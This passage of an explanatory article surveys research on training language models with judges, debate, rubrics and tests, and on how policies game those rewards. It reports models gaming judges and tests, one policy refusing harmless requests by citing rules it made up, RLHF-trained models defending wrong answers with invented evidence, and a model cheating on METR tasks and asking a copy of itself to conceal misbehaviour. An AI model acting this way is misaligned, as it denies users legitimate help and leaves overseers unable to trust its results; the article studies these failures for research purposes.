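Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters that started out dishonest. They instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers, and in some runs with the weakened judge they also told the critic to mislead the judge. The solver learned to ignore its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without them, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable but did not stop the solver from improving. The researchers consider this a mild test because dishonesty learned in training may be harder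 to remove than prompted dishonesty.

### Overhead or wall?

There is little sign that longer training would close the 2.6-point gap, as it would if debate only slowed learning. The solver's accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through the runs. Kenton and colleagues also made solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training play each other. Later critics did better than earlier ones for roughly the first 25 per cent of training, and later solvers for roughly the first 40 per cent. After that, neither role improved consistently.

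So debate training seems to limit how accurate the model can become, rather than just requiring more training to reach the same accuracy, at least with this judge and these rules. The researchers don't know why accuracy stopped rising. The low learning rate or interference between the two roles might be responsible, in which case better engineering could recover some of the lost accuracy without a better judge.

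A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge is part of the problem. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to state whether a solution was right reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could therefore learn to recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdict, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

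The task also made the judge's work harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. In the theory of debate, exposing one bad step is enough for the critic to win. Here, though, an answer with a bad step could still be correct by luck, and the judge had to solve the problem itself to find out. A task that rewarded sound reasoning might suit debate better, but RLVR would be a poor comparison for it, because a program that checks only final answers can't detect bad reasoning.

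### Tasks without known answers

In mathematics, the critic can appeal to a fixed truth. On subjective tasks, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones. Their judge and policy also come from the same family of models, and a person overseeing a far more capable system might make quite different mistakes.

Researchers have begun to train critics for open-ended tasks, but mostly with methods other than debate. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement it expects the response to fail, and a separate validator checks whether it does. The method then uses the result to train both the critic and the model that wrote the response. At the billing company, a critic might predict that the new code will lose refunds that are in progress, and a test could check this. The critic would gain nothing from empty rhetoric,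 but the method needs a validator that can check each requirement reliably.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a cooperative alternative. A judge rewards the critic when its criticism identifies a real weakness, the other model acts on it, and the revision improves what the critic meant to improve. This removes the critic's incentive to attack good work. The judge still decides what counts as a weakness and an improvement, so both models could learn to produce whatever it rates highly.

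A third approach trains the judge alongside the model. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns to tell reference answers from the model's own, while the model learns to write answers that the judge mistakes for reference answers. On whole-number multiplication, this worked as well as training with a program that checks the answers, which suggests that using a judge that improves with the model need not reduce capability. However, the task is very narrow, and the method requires a supply of good answers to imitate.

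These results don't show how much capability would be lost by training with debate on a task such as legal advice, where correct answers are missing. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and, in place of correct answers, scoring the results with a much stronger judge that takes no part in the training. That would measure the loss by the stronger judge's standards, and it would miss any mistake that both judges make.

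## How gaming the judge lowers performance

In the judge-only runs by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. Other experiments show more clearly how far performance can fall and what developers give up to prevent it.

### How selection finds the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model proposes several changes to the billing software, and the company adopts the one that its head engineer rates highest. Honest proposals are worth 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and she rates every one of them correctly. But one proposal in a hundred is worthless and contains a trick that makes her give it 100. If the values of the honest proposals follow a bell curve, the results are:

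| Proposals to choose from | Average rating of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

An engineer might ask an AI for several proposals and pick the one she rates highest, when each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a trick that inflates its rating. With 10 proposals, the chance that at least one contains the trick is less than 10 per cent, so it is worth looking for the best one. With 100, the chance is 63 per cent. The engineer sees only her ratings, which keep improving. Reinforcement learning can lower performance more quickly, because each time the trick earns a reward, training makes it more common.

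Purely random errors do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a judge whose rating is the true value plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves, a proposal rated r points above average has an expected true value of

r × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise))

points above average, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every high rating is luck. With a standard deviation of 10 for each, the best-rated of 1,000 proposals gets a rating about 46 points above average but is worth only 23 points more than average. A perfect judge would have found one worth 32 more. The noise wastes some of the search, but choosing from more proposals still helps.

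Performance falls only if the judge's errors are concentrated among the answers it rates highest. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### Curves of rise and decline

Measuring this with people would have taken too many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used these as the judge.

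The researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the policy from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer))].

Here E is an average over the answers that the new policy generates, and the two P's are the probabilities that the new policy and the starting model assign to an answer. If these probabilities are the same for every answer, the KL divergence is 0. The curves use its square root, d.

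In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the judge picks one. The true gain over the starting model followed

R(d) = d(a − b d).

For reinforcement learning, it followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d).

In both formulas, a describes how quickly optimisation improves performance at first, and b describes how quickly the judge's errors offset that gain. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

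With a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = 5, where it is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. At d = 10 the gain is zero, and beyond that the model does worse than with no optimisation. These values are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question, and the largest d in the experiment was about 3.2.

With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at a distance of d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at d = e^(a/b). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about 2.7 and disappears at about 7.4. We can't compare these distances with those for best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak in the experiments.

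Larger reward models had a smaller b, so performance fell more slowly. Policy size mattered less. Performance peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, although the larger one had less to gain. But the researchers tested only these two sizes and warn that the curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately.

Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in performance and may have made it worse.

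### Persuasion instead of skill

Gaming the judge can limit or reduce a model's capability in three ways. Training effort can go into making answers more persuasive instead of more correct. Performance can fall, sometimes far below its starting level. And a developer who tries to prevent both may have to give up some real improvement.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the first two harms on school-level word problems. He trained two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) against frozen judges in 12 pairings. Each judge read a problem and a solution, and answered yes or no without reasoning first.

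Judges came to accept more of the policy's answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this. But accuracy on new problems rose by at most 0.04 on average in any pairing, about one standard error. When he rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 and the smaller one's by 0.022, though the smaller gain could be chance.

So the larger policy had something to learn but did not learn it from the judges' rewards. The smaller policy's lack of progress cannot be attributed to the judge, because it made no clear progress with correct answers either.

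The judge did affect how far accuracy fell. The table gives percentages for the smaller policy, whose accuracy started at 33 per cent. "Judge's skill" is the chance, before training, that the judge would score a random right answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's skill | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's final accuracy |
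|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 89 | 16 | 47 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 84 | 27 | 86 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 84 | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 83 | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 76 | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 76 | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 74 | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| None (correct answers) | – | – | – | 32 |

The smaller policy scored no lower when trained with the best judge than when trained on correct answers, but it scored 30 points lower with the worst judge. The larger policy ended at 65 per cent when trained on correct answers, 61 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 43 with the 1.5-billion one. The four-point difference is close to the noise in a test of 200 problems, but the 22-point difference isn't.

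The wrong answers were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions with a faulty set-up or an arithmetic slip. Accuracy on the training samples rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings that Wang checked, this was mostly because the policy gave its usual answer more consistently. A developer watching that accuracy might have taken the rise as a sign that the policies were learning.

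Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied models that judge their own answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote several answers to each word problem, decided which were correct, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without a long chain of reasoning. Over two rounds of training, its approval of its own answers rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

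After the training, other models used as judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers. For a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters, the share rose from 57 to 77 per cent.

However, the policy didn't lose much skill. When Zhou rewarded correct answers in the same set-up, accuracy rose by only 0.03, so using the judge's reward instead lost roughly that much accuracy. The greater harm was that the developer would have believed a model with 20 per cent accuracy was right 94 per cent of the time.

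Such overestimates are limited by how often the policy is wrong. If its accuracy is A, the approval rate can exceed the accuracy by at most 1 − A. At an accuracy of 0.20, the largest possible gap is 0.80, and the observed gap was 0.74. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy started at 0.84, and the gap after self-training was only about 0.09. Gaming is therefore most dangerous on tasks the policy usually fails, which are also the tasks where it has most to learn.

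Whether gaming occurs also depends on chance. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval rose sharply in three of five runs without any change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

Neither experiment shows that training on a judge's verdicts must fail. Wang's judges gave one-word answers, but the solver trained by Kenton and colleagues had a judge that reasoned at length, and it improved a great deal even without a critic. Wang's and Zhou's runs were also short, and their models improved little even when trained on correct answers. These runs are therefore weak evidence about the cost in a long run where training on the goal itself would have produced a large gain.

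### The judge's quality or the gap

A judge that works today may not work for a stronger policy. If the amount of gaming depends on the gap between policy and judge, developers will have to improve the judge along with the policy. If it depends more on the judge's own quality, a good judge may last longer.

Wang tried to separate the two explanations by comparing pairings in which the judge's lead over the policy differed. In one, the small policy faced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about six times its size. In another, the larger policy faced the 7-billion-parameter one, about five times its size. The judge's lead was greater in the first pairing, in skill as well as size. If that lead were decisive, the first judge should have resisted gaming for at least as long as the second.

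The small policy took about 26 training steps to close half the gap between its judge's initial acceptance rate for wrong answers and 100 per cent, while the larger policy took about 90 steps against the better judge. A second comparison, also planned in advance, gave the same result.

Across all 12 pairings, better judges ended up accepting fewer additional wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69). The gap was more weakly correlated with additional wrong answers (−0.30), and that correlation could be chance. But 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Neither the gap nor the judge's quality clearly predicted how soon gaming began.

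The test also covered an easier case than human oversight of very capable systems, where the judge would be clearly weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Still, the result agrees with the finding by Engels and colleagues that, in debates, the judge's ability matters more than the gap between judge and debaters.

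A judge's size alone is a poor guide to its quality. Within each family, the larger judge held up better. But when the judge had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the small policy eventually closed 37 per cent of the distance with Qwen, 67 per cent with Llama and 85 per cent with OLMo.

### Gaming in open-ended tasks

Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers need another standard for grading them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model, as the reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores, then trained three policies on the smaller judges' scores.

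When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning, every policy eventually learned to game them. The rewards rose towards the maximum, while the reference judge's scores improved and then fell. Using larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

When policies were trained with judges that reasoned before giving a score, the reference judge's scores kept rising to the end of training, but at least one policy earned its scores by gaming the reference judge. This policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, refused harmless requests by citing rules it had made up, and added text that praised the refusal. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. The reference judge kept giving such outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

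The same 8-billion-parameter policy was nearly useless as a writing assistant, but the only measures available placed it among the best writers in the world. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, it scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted how well each worked for training. On a fixed set of answers, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge slightly more closely than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did. Yet only the policies trained on the smaller judge kept the reference judge's approval.

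The reasoning judges worked this way only if they had first learned from the reference judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without it led to the usual decline. This may be because judges that reason alike also make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools one will fool the other. If so, Kenton and colleagues' suggestion to score results with a much stronger judge will work best if the two judges have little in common.

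Judges can also miss serious faults when nobody has shown that gaming took place. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge approved at least one of 128 answers on 96 per cent of programming problems, although 67 per cent of the answers were not valid Python. The cause is unknown, but Fetanat says it may have been a fault in loading the trained model. An automatic syntax check, which takes almost no computation, would have exposed the problem.

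### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such answers fool people too. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then paid 45 people to judge whether answers from before and after training were correct. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

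Approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14 on the programs, but correctness barely changed. People also accepted more wrong answers after training, with the share rising from 41 to 65 per cent under one of the two rewards used for the questions. On the programs, their overall error rate rose from 31 to 46 per cent.

Nobody had asked either model to mislead people, but the question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The other model's programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

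The rewards came from models of human preferences for the questions and from two simple tests for the programs. So tricks that worked on an automatic judge also worked on these people, who had played no part in the training. The time limits probably made them easier to fool, and an expert with a whole day might have caught many of the errors.

However, an increase in human checkers' errors doesn't prove that the judge's reward caused it. Kirchner and colleagues found that people also made more mistakes when checking a model trained only on correct answers. But their model had become much more accurate, while Wen and colleagues' models had not.

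Debate improved people's verdicts in later experiments by Carro and colleagues, but those experiments didn't test gaming, because nobody had trained the debaters against the judges.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to stop training early, although a developer without correct answers has to guess when. On the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1, stopping at either d = 3 or d = 7 gives a gain of 2.1, against 2.5 at the peak, so a moderate mistake in timing reduces the gain by 16 per cent. The larger loss is the improvement that further training on the goal itself would have brought.

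Another common defence subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent gaming of their non-reasoning judges.

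Staying close to the starting model also limits what the policy can learn. Suppose the best repair for a billing fault needs an approach that the starting model tries once in a million attempts. To use that approach every time, the policy would need a KL divergence of at least log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, on that question. With a limit of 10, it could use it at most about 76 per cent of the time. The limit applies equally whether the unusual approach is a trick or a real discovery.

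Developers can instead retrain the judge as the policy changes, using new judgements of the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k such rounds would raise the final gain from reinforcement learning by

b × d × log k.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 gains nothing. Two rounds of half that distance would gain about 2.6 in total, nearly twice the peak of a single run. The researchers did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Each round would also require paying for new judgements.

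More data at the start would give a more accurate judge, but the returns shrink quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. When data limits the gain, the gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, so doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would require about a trillion.

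Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support this slow growth. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured the best gain each could produce through best-of-n. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest reward model a curve based on log M fitted about as well. More comparisons always help, so a lack of data sets no fixed limit, but the overhead soon becomes enormous. They recommend letting the policy move further from the starting model only as log(pM) grows.

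Using several judges did not help much in Zhou's experiments. When judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they still accepted 55 per cent of the self-trained policy's wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65 per cent over three runs. When Zhou used their joint approval as the reward, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The judges tended to accept the same errors, so the policy could satisfy them all at once.

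A reasoning judge needs much more computation. Liu and colleagues used as many processors to run these judges as to train the policy. Judges that compared answers in pairs made training take about six times as long.

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the policy's was a more effective defence. The judge accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first, even though it could still see the policy's solution.

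In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's solution and approved the policy's answer only if it matched its own. When this judge provided the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers after two rounds of training. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so removing the reward for wrong answers did not by itself make the policy better at mathematics.

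This defence depends on the judge being able to do the task. Zhou's judge could solve 93 per cent of the word problems. On programming problems, committing to its own solution first made a judge with 8 billion parameters overestimate less, but made one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong, overestimate slightly more.

A judge who approves only what matches her own answer also can't reward work that is better than hers. The billing engineer in the earlier example could find the right fix only 20 per cent of the time but recognised 95 per cent of right fixes. If she had to find each fix herself before approving it, and her successes were independent of the model's, she would approve 20 per cent of the right ones. The company would need nearly five times as many proposals for each right fix it adopted, and it would never adopt one that she couldn't have found.

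The method also requires that it be clear whether two answers match. Two good legal opinions may have almost no sentences in common, so Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work might commit to marking criteria or tests in advance, but has not tried this.

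## Whether training on the goal itself avoids these costs

In the mathematics experiments, where known answers served as the goal, a solver trained on a judge's verdicts ended up less accurate than one trained on the answers. Most work has no answer key. To train its agent on correct billing, the company would have to write tests, but an agent could pass them all and still charge some customers twice, so the tests are a proxy too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats human ratings, AI verdicts and automatic checks as different rewards for the same kind of training. How much a developer gains by choosing automatic checks depends on how good the checks are.

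### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model has to write a feature that passes new tests without breaking the existing code. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which explained why the company had stopped using an older benchmark. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

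An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. Some tests rejected working code because they required details missing from the instructions. Others checked so little that an incomplete feature could pass. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15–24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, sometimes because a test required the exact name the original programmer had given a piece of code.

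These figures cast doubt on the high scores. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3 per cent passes 587 tasks, so at least 75 of those must be broken. Thin tests, lucky guesses and copying could each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

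OpenAI audited a benchmark rather than its training data, but training tasks built from project histories could easily have the same faults. Training on a task whose test no honest attempt can pass wastes computing power, and it can also teach the model to look for the answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a task, and in one of them it finds the original solution in the project's history and copies it. That attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. If training subtracts the average reward of 0.125, the copied solution gets 0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125.

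Ordinary mistakes in an answer key do less damage. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in their training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with a correct key. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, did worse once half the answers were wrong.

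A test suite with 30 per cent broken tasks may not be good enough for training. A method for finding hidden answers can earn a reward on many tasks, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key rewards a wrong answer to only one problem.

### When a model cheats on its tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests.

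The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so nobody knows whether Sol could have completed them without cheating. METR believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks.

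METR did not trace the cheating to any particular part of Sol's training, and thinks the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But a reward for passing tests would reinforce cheating whenever nobody detected it.

Penalising the cheating that developers detect may teach the model to hide it better. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents and had not trained the model's private reasoning to look innocent. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who trains on tests therefore needs people or other models to watch how the agent passes them, and any comparison with debate should include the work of monitoring.

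### Answers, judges and proofs on the same problems

Even with these flaws, training on checked answers usually improved models' mathematics more than training on a judge's verdicts did. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on the same 7,500 problems with several kinds of reward. One reward used the correct answers, another used a language model's verdict, and a third, their own method, used neither.

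In one method, the model attempts a problem eight times, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. An automatic system translates the problem into the proof language Lean and tries to prove that the candidate is right. If it succeeds, every attempt that gave this answer earns a reward. If it fails, the most common answer gets a small penalty, and the other answers get rewards that depend on how often they agree with one another.

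The table shows average scores on five sets of mathematics problems, as percentages.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Judge | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.2 | 38.7 | 37.3 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 48.4 | 43.8 | 46.9 |

Training on the judge's verdicts kept 76 per cent of the improvement from training on correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that improved most, and 86–88 per cent for the other two. With only three models, this difference may be chance, but if it is real, experiments in which models have little to learn could underestimate how much improvement is lost by training on a judge's verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 4.6 points is close to the 4.7 points that Kenton and colleagues found for judge-only training, although the models and problems were different.

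The published averages are inconsistent. In a summary of the same mathematics tests, all three models score higher after training with the proof checker than after training on correct answers. Training with the judge leaves them only 1.5 to 2.5 points behind training on correct answers, though it ranks last whichever averages are used. The loss also did not extend to every subject. On a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 per cent after training with the judge and 45.1 after training on correct answers.

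The proof checker's advantage over the judge probably comes from accepting fewer wrong answers. Of the answers the judge accepted, 75.9 per cent were right, compared with 84.5 per cent for the proof checker, although the judge accepted more of the right answers (96.1 per cent against 88.0). About 15 per cent of the "proved" answers were still wrong, which can happen when the problem is mistranslated into Lean and a valid proof answers a slightly different question. So even a formal proof is a proxy when the original problem is in ordinary language.

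When Chen and colleagues rewarded the most common answer even though the proof had failed, Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on both sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself helped only models that had already trained heavily on mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single answer to maximise agreement. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting tested.

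A model's earlier training can matter as much as the reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text, then on solutions with the reasoning written out. After this it could learn from eight examples, from its own majority votes, or from an answer key that was 70 per cent wrong. A developer with a poor judge might similarly do better to improve the starting model than to run the same training for longer, though they did not test a judge's verdict as a reward.

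### What rubrics can teach

Where no checker exists, a developer has to choose between proxies. The billing company wants code that its engineers can read and change, and no test can measure this fully. A judge could rate the code out of 10 or use a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for good work.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write a separate rubric for each question. In one version of the method, the reward is

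(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the rubric for a billing change requires it to handle half-finished payments (essential), to have functions short enough to follow (important) and to use clear names (optional). Code that handles the payments and has clear names but very long functions would earn 1.3 out of a possible 2.0, or 0.65. In the version that worked best, the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave a single score.

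Training with rubrics instead of a judge's direct ratings raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The science result is smaller but better evidence of increased capability, because the questions have known answers. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward in training and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

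Much of the benefit depends on what the rubric's author knows. In a further HealthBench experiment, the model scored 23.9 per cent after training on direct ratings and 31.7 per cent after training with a judge that could see a reference answer. It scored 35.9 per cent when trained with rubrics written from reference answers, but only 32.0 per cent with rubrics written without them. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the best automatic ones, at 34.8 per cent.

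A judge with the right information can even improve a model as capable as itself. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to plan research. Another model extracted research problems from published papers, along with ten requirements for a good plan for each problem. The Qwen model wrote plans after seeing only the problem, and a frozen copy of it graded them using the requirements. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 per cent of the problems, and thought they were more likely to lead to good results.

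That is a real gain in a task where checking by experiment would be slow and expensive. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were only predicting which ones would work better. The plans also grew much longer in early runs, so Goel and colleagues had to impose a strict length limit, much as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations instead of a rubric. A judge model learns to predict which of two papers will be more influential, then guides another model that proposes ideas. That model's ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than the comparison models' ideas. Citations record what other scientists later found useful, but fashionable topics also attract more of them, and a new idea has no citations yet.

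Rubrics can also help on tasks that have a checker but where success is too rare to learn from. When training compares several attempts at the same question, the model learns nothing if they all fail. With eight attempts and a 1 per cent chance of success on each, only about 8 per cent of questions would produce a success. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a search task where only about 6.5 per cent of the groups of attempts gave a useful signal. A more detailed automatic reward fixed this shortage but did not improve the search enough, and only the version with an expert's rubric improved results at both search depths tested. Two judge models from other model families, which did not see the rubric, also rated the resulting answers higher.

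### What a rubric leaves out

In other experiments, gains on the rubric disappeared under a different judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. They used either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and compared its verdicts with those of three leading models.

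As training went on, all three leading models rejected a growing share of the weak judge's new credits, meaning criteria it had just begun to mark as met. The share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited a point that was not stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one.

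On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to estimate when to stop training, without needing a better judge. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood stopped improving within 100 training steps of the point where the leading models' scores peaked.

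A better judge did not fix faults in the rubric itself. In medicine, the three leading models compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained with the strong judge. When they used the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions. When they judged overall quality without it, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

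The rubrics encouraged this because about 90 per cent of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Longer answers met more of the criteria and also contained more false claims. The leading models' verdicts are not a perfect standard either, and a general bias against long answers could explain part of their preference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias in a judge cannot make its scores fall while another judge's scores rise, but the effect of a bias against length would grow as answers got longer.

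A model can also stop learning from a rubric because it is too easy to satisfy. In an experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), for 41.2 per cent of questions, all eight answers eventually earned full marks, so the scores could not separate good answers from better ones. Some answers had earned high scores only by claiming to be correct. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it had to quote the text that met each criterion. For the billing company, the judge would credit a change only if it could point to the lines that protect half-finished payments.

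### Capability that people can use

An agent's ability is worth little to the company if nobody can tell when its work is sound. Proxy-trained agents may therefore have an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, for example, the more accurate model's solutions were harder for people to check.

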